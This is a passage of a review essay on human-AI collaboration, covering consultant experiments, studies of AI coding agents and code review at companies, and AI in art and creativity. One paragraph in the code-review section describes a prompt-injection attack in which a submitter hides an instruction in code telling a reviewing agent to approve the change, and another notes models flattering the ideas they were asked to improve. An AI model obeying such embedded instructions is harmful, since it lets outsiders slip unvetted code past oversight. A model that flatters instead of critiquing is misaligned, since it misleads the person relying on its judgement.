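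These results suggest that treating an agent like a human colleague brings little benefit, which bears on Shneiderman's concern. Nearly 95 per cent of the people working with an agent realised that it was one, and they were more businesslike with it than the few who didn't. But people who are used to AI may recognise it more easily and handle it better, so the experiment doesn't show that recognising the agent caused the difference.

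#### Consultants and their working styles

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some used GPT-4 and others worked without AI. On tasks about developing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they reached the correct answer 19 percentage points less often than consultants without it. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly.

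Those scores don't show how anyone worked with the model. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) later described how 244 consultants used GPT-4. About 60 per cent were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with it throughout the job. 14 per cent were "centaurs", who used it for selected parts and kept control of the rest. According to MIT Sloan, 27 per cent were "self-automators", who handed over the work and engaged little with it. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The labels can mislead readers who know them from chess, where a centaur who consults a program at every move works more like one of these cyborgs.

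Self-automators delegated to GPT-4, so calling it their teammate would overstate its role. Centaurs and the model had distinct roles, but that isn't enough to make a team, since a person and a spreadsheet also have distinct roles. Cyborgs came closest to teamwork because a long exchange allows both the common ground and the goal to change. All three groups used the same model, so whether anything like a team forms depends heavily on what the person does. However, the consultants chose their own styles, so any difference in their results may come from the kind of person who prefers each style.

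The 2026 account adds detail about people's behaviour, but not about newer systems. All three experiments used GPT-4-generation models on tasks that lasted at most a day, with a person present throughout. A user has fewer chances to behave like a cyborg when an agent works alone for hours, unless she interrupts it or it pauses for her input.

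## Programming with copilots and agents

Programmers have gone further than most people in handing AI systems work that takes hours. They also leave unusually good records, because services such as GitHub log who proposed each change, who approved it and when. Researchers can use these logs to follow thousands of people through their ordinary work. The logs are a much better measure of how many changes people made than of how valuable those changes were.

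### From finishing lines to handing over changes

Code editors could complete what a programmer was typing long before language models existed. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with IntelliSense, a 1996 feature of Microsoft's Visual Basic that suggested names to fit the code already written. In 2021 OpenAI published Codex, a language model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code, which solved 28.8 per cent of 164 short test problems at the first attempt. GitHub's Copilot, built on Codex, became generally available in June 2022. From 2023, editors such as Cursor let programmers describe a change in a chat and inspect the result. Agents that could take on a whole task followed in 2024 and 2025.

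In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort AI coding tools into three generations, each of which changes the programmer's job: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| | Autocomplete | Agent alongside her | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Starts a line or writes a comment | Describes a change in a few sentences | Writes down the whole task in advance |
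| Steer | Accepts or rejects every few seconds | Interrupts, corrects and asks again | Mostly waits |
| Test | Runs the program herself | Runs it, or has the agent run the tests | Checks that the agent's tests cover the right cases |
| Review | Reads each line as it appears | Reads the changed files | Reads a finished pull request |

A vague specification does little harm with autocomplete, because the programmer sees at once that the next line is wrong. With an agent working alone, she may find out hours later, when the misunderstanding has spread through a dozen files. Steering an agent can also be slow. One senior engineer at Microsoft reported that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts and then several more about errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer attended meetings or reviewed other people's work while waiting.

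Some people skip the last row of the table. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming in which you forget that the code exists. The programmer Simon Willison doesn't count it as vibe coding if somebody has reviewed, tested and understood every line, even if a model wrote all of it. The most extreme case that Michels and colleagues describe is Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred agents at once on a single project without reading what they wrote. Steinberger could have read the code, but the retired nurse with the choir app can't, so she has to judge her program by whether it seems to work.

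### Trials that timed programmers

Early trials of autocomplete gave encouraging results. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that Sida Peng and his co-authors found that programmers with Copilot finished a set task 56 per cent faster. In field experiments at companies, Cui and co-authors measured an average gain in output of 26 per cent, with larger gains among recent hires.

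METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then got the opposite result. Between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without permission to use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

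METR (2026) has since reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the original developers returned and took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

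METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to the tools' effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, six of them take nine hours each and the other four take two, so AI saves 38 hours out of 100. If the developer leaves out those last four because he doesn't want to do them by hand, the experiment records a saving of only 10 per cent.

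METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup, but calls them very weak evidence of its size. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools, and the newer experiment can't provide a reliable new figure. Asking developers how much time they saved doesn't solve the problem, because METR's first study found such estimates quite unreliable.

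### Counting pull requests at Microsoft

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. It estimates that engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they would have without the agents (interval 14.5 to 33.7 per cent), using colleagues who never used the agents as the basis for comparison. The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance.

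Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the figure describes the benefit of adding agents to older AI tools. It is accurate only if the adopters would not have sped up anyway for some other reason. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1 per cent), so the adopters were not already pulling ahead. The check can't rule out that some people tried an agent in January because they were starting a busy project.

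A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 per cent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50 per cent more when they used it on five or more. Cause and effect are harder to separate here, because engineers with many simple changes to make have more reason to use an agent. Copilot CLI users showed about twice the gain of Claude Code users. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

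### The company that set out to double its output

The longest record comes from a medium-sized software company that does not want to be named. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

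#### How the study isolates the effect of AI

Early adopters of AI had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted it, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with his or her own past, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. If a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 1.5 divided by 1.2, a gain of 25 per cent. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because the developers adopted AI at different times.

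In the study's preferred version, the calculation is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month + effect of adoption + effect of accumulated use

The month term controls for anything that affected all developers at once, such as a holiday or the email itself. Accumulated use is the amount of code AI had written for a developer up to the previous month. The calculation includes only the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted AI.

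The design assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in step with their colleagues'. The gap between the two groups held steady in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. The assumption would still fail if the keenest people changed how they worked for other reasons in the same month they started using AI.

#### What happened to output

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the two effects together had raised output by an estimated 46 per cent, which is about half of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. The rest is a company-wide rise that can't be attributed to AI or to anything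 else under this design.

Although a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, the developers do not seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Fixes and new features increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues conclude that people were not gaming the measure, but add that none of these checks measures the value of the additional code. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70 per cent.

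The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The simplest model gives an average gain of 42 per cent over all the months after adoption. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to calendar time rather than to AI, and so understate a benefit that grows with use. That may be right, but accumulated use is also partly a result of productivity, because people who finish more work have more code for AI to write.

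Most of the gain was in new code. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect could be zero. Michels and colleagues conjecture that much of the disagreement between studies arises because AI speeds up work on new code but helps little, or does harm, in old and complicated projects. The newer projects at this company also used more modern programming languages, which might explain the difference instead. METR's second experiment is weak evidence against the conjecture. Its new recruits included people from younger and smaller projects, and their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers.

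#### What happened to review

By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests carried an AI label. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company handled the extra reviewing mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
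| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The last row looks stable only because it is a share of a much larger total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The table leaves out pull requests that no person reviewed, which rose from 11 per cent of the total to 32 per cent while the total tripled. By April 2026, the company was producing nearly as many changes without human review as it had produced altogether a year earlier.

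He and colleagues looked for signs of damage and found none. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. These measures catch only mistakes that somebody notices soon, so the study can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. For example, if an agent broke the online shop's voucher rule and no customer complained for three months, the change would count as a success on every measure.

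### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much of the gains carried through from merged pull requests to products that people use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools.

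| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and AI has sped up the early stages most. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight, a stage then works like this:

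output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When the two inputs, code and human work, are both set to 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to do their part. If the output then passes through a second stage of the same kind, the 26 per cent gain shrinks to 10 per cent. The equal weights on the two inputs are only an illustration, and measured gains are larger, partly because agents now help with later stages too.

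The table doesn't prove that reviewers are holding back useful software. Lines of code are a poor measure to start from, since a model may use fifty lines where a person would use ten. And a project that releases monthly will keep doing so however much code arrives, though each release may contain more.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen more modestly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the additional apps aren't very good, or people need time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies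 write for themselves.

Other counts show the same gap. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, yet has raised programmers' contributions to online projects by only 3.6 per cent. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that after agents arrived, the number of new packages grew by 23 per cent on PyPI, the main library of shared Python code, and by 123 per cent on its counterpart for the language Rust. It cautions that such counts do not measure the growth in usable software. Colleagues' time can also be the bottleneck. An engineer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that one person's speed with AI "can slow down the entire project team", because others have to review and maintain the results.

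If people are the bottleneck, a better model may not help much. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tests this using an interruption in access to Claude Fable 5, which a US export control directive made unavailable for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a well-known coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, but the interval (−1.4 to +4.3) includes zero. Hua also found that developers who switched to newer models at other times in 2026 merged 2.4 per cent more pull requests a week than those who didn't switch, but that interval (−4.9 to +10.2) includes zero too.

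The merge rate had little room to rise because people in both comparisons already merged well over 90 per cent of their pull requests. The weekly count had more room, but it gives hard and easy changes equal weight. Hua's results are consistent with the bottleneck explanation, but also with the possibility that programmers use better models to attempt harder things.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

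If human review is slowing everything down, one response is to drop it. Many programmers already have. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from Hua's study, the author merged 95 per cent, and in 90 per cent nobody else had approved the change. Authors merged their own changes almost as often in projects to which they had no public connection. Companies and large open-source projects usually do require a second person, and it is their rule that Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, wants to abolish for most changes. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, presents no new experiment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

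1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce conventions, pass on knowledge and keep everyone aware of how the code is changing.
2. Agents can serve each of these purposes at least as well as people, more cheaply and faster.
3. When an agent has written the code, human review gives no real assurance. The code looks plausible, its errors don't show in a diff, and reviewers approve it because it reads well and the tests pass.
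4. Human review can't keep pace either. The faster agents write, the longer the queue becomes and the more hurried each review.
5. Reviewing takes 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working hours at large organisations. That cost stays the same, while the number of defects that only a person would catch keeps falling.
6. So a separate agent should review routine changes, and people should step in only when it reports uncertainty or when the risk is high.

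The fourth premise has the best support. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers did fall behind the number of changes, and reviews became thinner. Monperrus could also cite the company's steady revert rate as a sign that little was lost, but people there still reviewed two-thirds of pull requests, and nobody tried what he proposes.

#### How people judge AI-written changes

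The third premise is about reviewers, who describe themselves quite differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than those written by people. If they were still unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 44 per cent would block an AI system's pull request, compared with 19 per cent for a person's. They were also less willing to treat tests as sufficient for AI-written changes, and 55 per cent said working through the critical cases themselves was what usually convinced them, compared with 29 per cent for changes by people.

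People do not always review code as carefully as they say, especially when they have twice as many pull requests to review. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and co-authors in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Telling them that AI had written it made no detectable difference, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. In a smaller study by Tang and co-authors, with 28 participants, people who knew that a model had written the code checked some things more and were better at repairing it. Wariness may therefore help, but reviewers can still miss errors in complex code, and agents tend to propose large changes. AI-labelled pull requests in the study by He and colleagues had a median of 66 changed lines, against 41 for others. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that commits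 made with agents are larger than those people make alone.

Monperrus is right that human review of AI-written code is weaker than it looks, but his claim that it gives no real assurance goes too far. The same company's reviewers left about 9 per cent more comments on AI-labelled changes than on comparable ones by the same author, which they would not do if they were approving everything without scrutiny. If long, complex changes are the problem, a team could require its agents to propose shorter ones before giving up on human review.

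Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, offer evidence that both sides can use. They examined 9,428 pull requests that agents made to popular Python projects up to November 2025. The projects merged 77 per cent of them, with rates ranging from 90 per cent for OpenAI's Codex to 38 per cent for Devin. The merged changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often. Monperrus can conclude that agents write sound code. A defender of review can answer that the projects had already rejected nearly a quarter of the agents' changes, and that nobody knows how many bugs those would have added. The agents also worked mostly on repetitive, clearly defined tasks.

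#### What the benchmark shows

For the second premise, Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from popular Python projects. To solve one, a system has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. He says the best agents now solve more than 80 per cent of the problems.

The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the subset that model developers usually report. It covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests make agents look worse than they are and familiar problems make them look better, so the score isn't a reliable measure of how good they are, though they have clearly improved enormously since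 the first systems solved under 2 per cent.

Even a sound benchmark of this kind would measure the wrong skill. Fixing a reported bug means making a known test pass, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported and no test covers. Monperrus does cite work on review itself, including a model called CodeReviewer whose comments were comparable to trained people's on a significant fraction of cases, but that falls short of matching reviewers on everything they do.

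Monperrus's own sources also complicate the comparison. He quotes a study of Microsoft which concluded that code reviews rarely find deep bugs and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. That lowers the standard an agent must meet on defects, but it makes spreading knowledge more important, and his case there is weaker. He proposes that agents write explanations and summaries for each change, but colleagues have less reason to read them if they don't have to approve the change. He admits that informal conversations between colleagues would suffer and suggests replacing them with mentoring and pair programming, which would take some of the time his plan saves.

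#### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

An agent that reviews another agent's work is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose agents introduce a fault in ten of every hundred changes, and a reviewing agent normally catches eight of those ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, two faulty changes are approved. But if both run on similar models, the reviewer is likely to miss the same faults the writer missed. If it catches only three of the ten, seven faulty changes are approved.

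Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it, particularly security faults. He proposes using several agents based on different models, requiring them to agree, and adding models specialised in security. This should help, but the proposal depends on how often different models miss the same fault, and he gives no figure for that. People are not fully independent of the models either, as the shared errors in forecasting showed, but they do have access to information outside the code, such as last week's meeting about vouchers.

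Monperrus calls agents' reviews "deterministic", which is also wrong for most current systems, since the same change may pass one review and fail the next. A team could take advantage of this variation by running the review several times, but that would measure how consistent the agent is, not whether it is right.

Another weakness is that a stranger who submits code can hide an instruction in a comment or a name within it, telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus calls this a new kind of attack that doesn't work on human reviewers, and says that no complete defence exists. Yet he expects open-source projects, which accept code from anybody, to be among the main beneficiaries of agent review, because their volunteers are short of time. Some of these projects have instead tightened their rules on AI. Michels and colleagues report that Rust has banned "vibecoded" contributions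 and that the Linux kernel requires people to label AI-assisted ones.

#### The cases left to people

Monperrus still reserves some work for people: high-risk changes, new architectural choices, security-critical parts of regulated systems, code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that nobody has given the agent.

That last exception could cover many cases. The shop's free-delivery bug looked routine, but the right repair depended on a voucher rule that nobody had settled. An agent that saw only the code and the issue would have had no reason to report uncertainty, so a person who saw only the agent's approval wouldn't have known to look. The exception works only if someone can recognise these cases in advance. If a reviewing agent chooses which changes to pass to people, its blind spots affect what people see as well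 as which faults it finds.

He and colleagues recommend, more modestly, that companies decide beforehand which changes may go in without human review, set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, and keep track of the code that no person has looked at. A company could also have people review a random sample of the changes its agents approved and count the faults they find. Monperrus's fifth premise is that this number is already too small to justify human review, but neither Monperrus nor He and colleagues report it.

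## Artistic practice and authorship

A picture or story can't be checked for errors the way a bill can, and artists often work out what they want while making it. This makes it harder to tell whether an AI system has improved an artist's work and how much of the result the artist controlled. Copyright officials still have to judge control when they decide whether someone who used an image generator is the author of the picture.

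### From AARON to image generators

Harold Cohen had represented Britain as a painter at the 1966 Venice Biennale before he learned to program in California. In the early 1970s he began AARON, a program that made drawings by itself, and he kept changing it until he died in 2016. Cohen wrote rules for what he thought a person needs to know to draw, such as the difference between a closed shape and an open one. AARON never learned from other people's pictures. It applied the rules to whatever it had drawn so far and made some choices at random, so Cohen could not predict a particular drawing.

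The early drawings were abstract, and Cohen coloured some of them by hand. In the 1980s he added rules about plants and the human body, and later about colour. He used to joke that he would be the first artist to have a posthumous exhibition of new work. Towards the end of his life he went back to colouring the drawings himself, on a touch screen.

Cohen let his program AARON compose each drawing, but he wrote the rules that determined what kinds of drawing it could make. If it drew an arm badly, he could look for the rule responsible and rewrite it. A person who types a prompt into a current image generator is in almost the opposite position, because she can ask for a particular picture but did not write the model and cannot find the part that determines how arms look.

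Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of robed figures in front of a huge round window, shows how much an artist can achieve by prompting and selecting. Allen made it in 2022 with Midjourney, a commercial image generator that usually returns four pictures for each prompt. The user can pick one, ask for variations on it or reword the prompt. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Allen used more than 600 prompts. He also retouched the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair.

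Many programs let an artist redo part of a picture by marking a region, such as a hand, and describing what should be there. The model fills in that region and leaves the rest unchanged. After dozens of such changes, the picture is closer to a collage than to the output of a single prompt.

Other artists choose what the model learns from. Anna Ridler photographed about 10,000 tulips and trained a model on them for her video work *Mosaic Virus*. This gives her some of the control Cohen had, because a model trained only on her photographs can draw on nothing else. It also takes months of work that users of commercial generators don't have to do.

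### Two graphic novellas

Some artists put their effort into the whole process, from first idea to finished book. *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a journal kept from June to September 2025 to document the making of two graphic novellas about AI and government, *Fork the Vote* and *The Steward*. Ackerman gave language models separate roles, such as story specialist and layout specialist. A brainstorming session with Google's Gemini produced about 50 story ideas. When the models praised the ideas they were supposed to improve, Ackerman added the role of a hostile critic, called the "Red Team".

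Some of the models' criticism changed the books. A model criticized the script of *Fork the Vote* as "telling and not showing" when asked whether it would make a good comic, so Ackerman turned the story's abstract software agents into characters with bodies. But Ackerman kept a line of dialogue that a model said didn't suit the heroine. A human reader noticed a more basic problem: *The Steward* never explained why people would put up with such an overbearing AI. Ackerman rewrote the opening to show the crisis that had led them to accept it.

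The artist had less say over how the books looked. Ackerman had planned a rough, textured style for one and *ligne claire*, the clean, even outlines familiar from Tintin, for the other. The image generators could produce either style in a single picture, but when the same character appeared in a new pose or setting, the style often drifted towards what Ackerman calls "Cinematic American Realism". Neither better prompts nor switching between four image tools fixed this. Ackerman suspects that American comics dominate the training data but could not check this in the study. Ackerman rejected one model's suggestion to edit the pictures by hand, because the project was meant to test what AI tools could do, and adopted the style that the generators could maintain.

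In this case, someone who overruled a model about a single line of dialogue accepted a default that affected every page. This doesn't show that artists must accept such defaults, since an illustrator with no such rule could have fixed the drawings.

*Fork the Vote* took about 18 days to produce and *The Steward* about four, although the books are of similar length. Ackerman, who learned to use the layout program InDesign from a language model during the first book, takes this as evidence that the workflow develops the artist's own skills. That would support the claim that people can do more after working with AI, but the comparison is weak. The figures count calendar days instead of hours, some groundwork for *The Steward* was already complete, and the second book reused the first one's template. Most people are also faster at their second book. Nobody tested how well Ackerman could lay out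 a page without the model.

### Artists' complaints about lost agency

The problem with the novellas' style is an example of a wider complaint. *Augmenting Human Creativity with AI*, by Dingler, Giaccardi and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar where 27 researchers, artists and practitioners discussed generative tools. Baptiste Caramiaux, who had reviewed how artists use AI, argued there that the latest systems have reduced artists' agency over the technology, materially as well as culturally and politically. Dave Murray-Rust compared large models to masses whose gravity pulls creative work in particular directions. The pull comes partly from the text box, which leaves out rhythm, texture and gesture, and partly from what he called the "make it shiny" button, which turns rough work into something polished and bland.

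Courtney Reed gave the example of software that turns a recording of someone's speaking voice into a polished singing voice. A father could use it to send his daughter a flawless "Happy Birthday". A listener scoring the recordings might prefer the software's version, but the daughter may have wanted to hear her father sing. If he wanted that too, the software has raised the score without helping him achieve his aim.

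Participants also debated whether creators were becoming curators of what algorithms produce. Some wanted smaller models that artists can train and understand. Mona Hedayati, for instance, trained a sound generator on a small collection of politically charged recordings to get unexpected results. One working group wanted tools that let people intervene between the prompt and the finished output. Other artists make art out of the systems' faults. In *The Models*, the artist duo dmstfctn casts language models as improvising actors in the Italian *commedia dell'arte*, displaying their inventions and servility.

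These views come from people who chose to attend a seminar on the subject, so they don't show how common the complaints are. But the cases above confirm Caramiaux's point about material control. Cohen could rewrite any part of AARON, whereas Ackerman could only try another supplier's model and get the same drift.

### Support, synergy and symbiosis

"Tool" and "partner" are rough labels for the different ways people create with AI. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) proposes three modes. In **Support**, the system carries out well-defined operations and the person keeps full control, as when a graphic designer has software adjust the brightness of a batch of photographs. In **Synergy**, the person and the system respond to each other, as when a novelist asks a language model for continuations, gets some he would never have thought of, and reshapes the ones he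 likes. In **Symbiosis**, the two form a single creative system and their contributions become hard to separate. This mode is still largely theoretical, according to the paper, which gives the hypothetical example of a composer whose brain signals drive a music program while its music influences what she imagines next.

The Synergy mode in this scheme differs from the synergy that the experiments measured, because it does not depend on scores. The novelist could enjoy a long exchange with the model and still write a worse book than he would have written alone.

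The modes differ on two scales. *Autonomy* is how far the system can operate without direct human control. Its five levels range from a fixed, predictable program to one that may revise its own goals. *Agency* is how much people perceive the system as influencing the work. At the lowest level, the system only has effects. At the next, it adapts to the situation and chooses among alternatives, and at the highest, people credit it with purposes.

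| Case | Closest mode | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AARON | Support, by its fixed rules | It composed whole drawings |
| Layout lessons for the novellas | Support | None |
| Criticism of the novellas' scripts | Synergy | None |
| The novellas' drift in style | None | Large influence without any exchange |
| Allen's 600 prompts | Support or Synergy | Depends on how Allen saw it |

AARON followed fixed rules and did not learn from Cohen's reactions, which puts it near the bottom of the autonomy scale. Yet it could finish a drawing while he was out of the room, which is more than helping with the routine parts. The scale describes how a user relates to a finished system, but most of Cohen's creative work went into writing the system.

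The novellas fit better, because Gaggioli and colleagues allow several modes within one project. Ackerman received layout lessons from one model and argued about the script with another. The drift in style fits neither mode, because the image generators shaped every page by failing to follow instructions, not through anything like dialogue.

Allen's case shows a problem with defining agency by perception. Two people could type the same prompts and choose the same pictures, yet the scheme would put them in different modes if one treated Midjourney as a partner with ideas of its own and the other treated it as a slot machine. The scheme therefore describes the artist's experience of the work more than it identifies who determined the result.

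Gaggioli and colleagues cite the *Pangolin Scales Dress*, which turns the wearer's brain activity into movement and light, as a present-day example of Symbiosis. Musical and visual ideas come back to the imaginary composer, but their account of the dress mentions none coming back to the wearer, so by that standard the dress is closer to an unusual instrument.

### Better works, less variety

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness than unaided ones. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored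 low on a separate creativity test, and the highest scorers gained little.

The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. To measure this, researchers use a model to turn each story into a long list of numbers, so that stories with similar content get similar lists. The likeness of two lists, *a* and *b*, is then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Averaging over all pairs of stories gives a figure for the whole collection. Raters could hardly have noticed the loss of variety, because each read only about six stories.

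*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) reports a related pattern outside the laboratory, based on more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced 25 per cent more works, and each view of their work became 50 per cent more likely to earn a "favourite". Their most original subjects became more original, but their average subject became less so, and their visual style became less novel both at its peak and on average. The artists chose whether to adopt the tools, so other changes in how they worked may explain part of these results. Favourites also measure popularity on one website rather than artistic quality.

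Both studies used systems that are now several generations old, but later work has mostly confirmed that models tend to repeat themselves. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch re-examined experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine ChatGPT users independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Choosing a different model may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. The default style shared by Ackerman's four image tools looks like the same problem.

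At the Dagstuhl seminar, Justin Weisz described IBM's studies of two brainstorming tools, a bot that joins a group's chat and a shared canvas with AI-generated sticky notes. According to Dingler and colleagues, the best ideas had contributions from both people and AI, but the presence of AI ideas tended to make the group's ideas less diverse. In Ju and Aral's study of advertisements, the texts that people wrote with an agent were likewise more alike than those written by two people.

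Two other studies suggest the loss is avoidable. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), Wan and Kalman changed Doshi and Hauser's design so that the plot ideas came from ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes, all played by a model. Ideas from the same character had an average similarity of 0.92, while ideas from different characters averaged 0.20. Stories based on them were as varied as stories written without AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people earlier ideas for using everyday objects before asking for their own. When many of the earlier ideas came from AI, people's ideas became more diverse collectively but no more creative individually, which is nearly the reverse of what Doshi and Hauser found.

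The sameness therefore seems to come largely from many people using the same default source. Experimenters can supply ten characters, but a writer at home usually opens the same assistant as everyone else and gets its most likely answer. She could ask for something stranger, but she has little reason to if the first idea improves her story and she never sees anyone else's.

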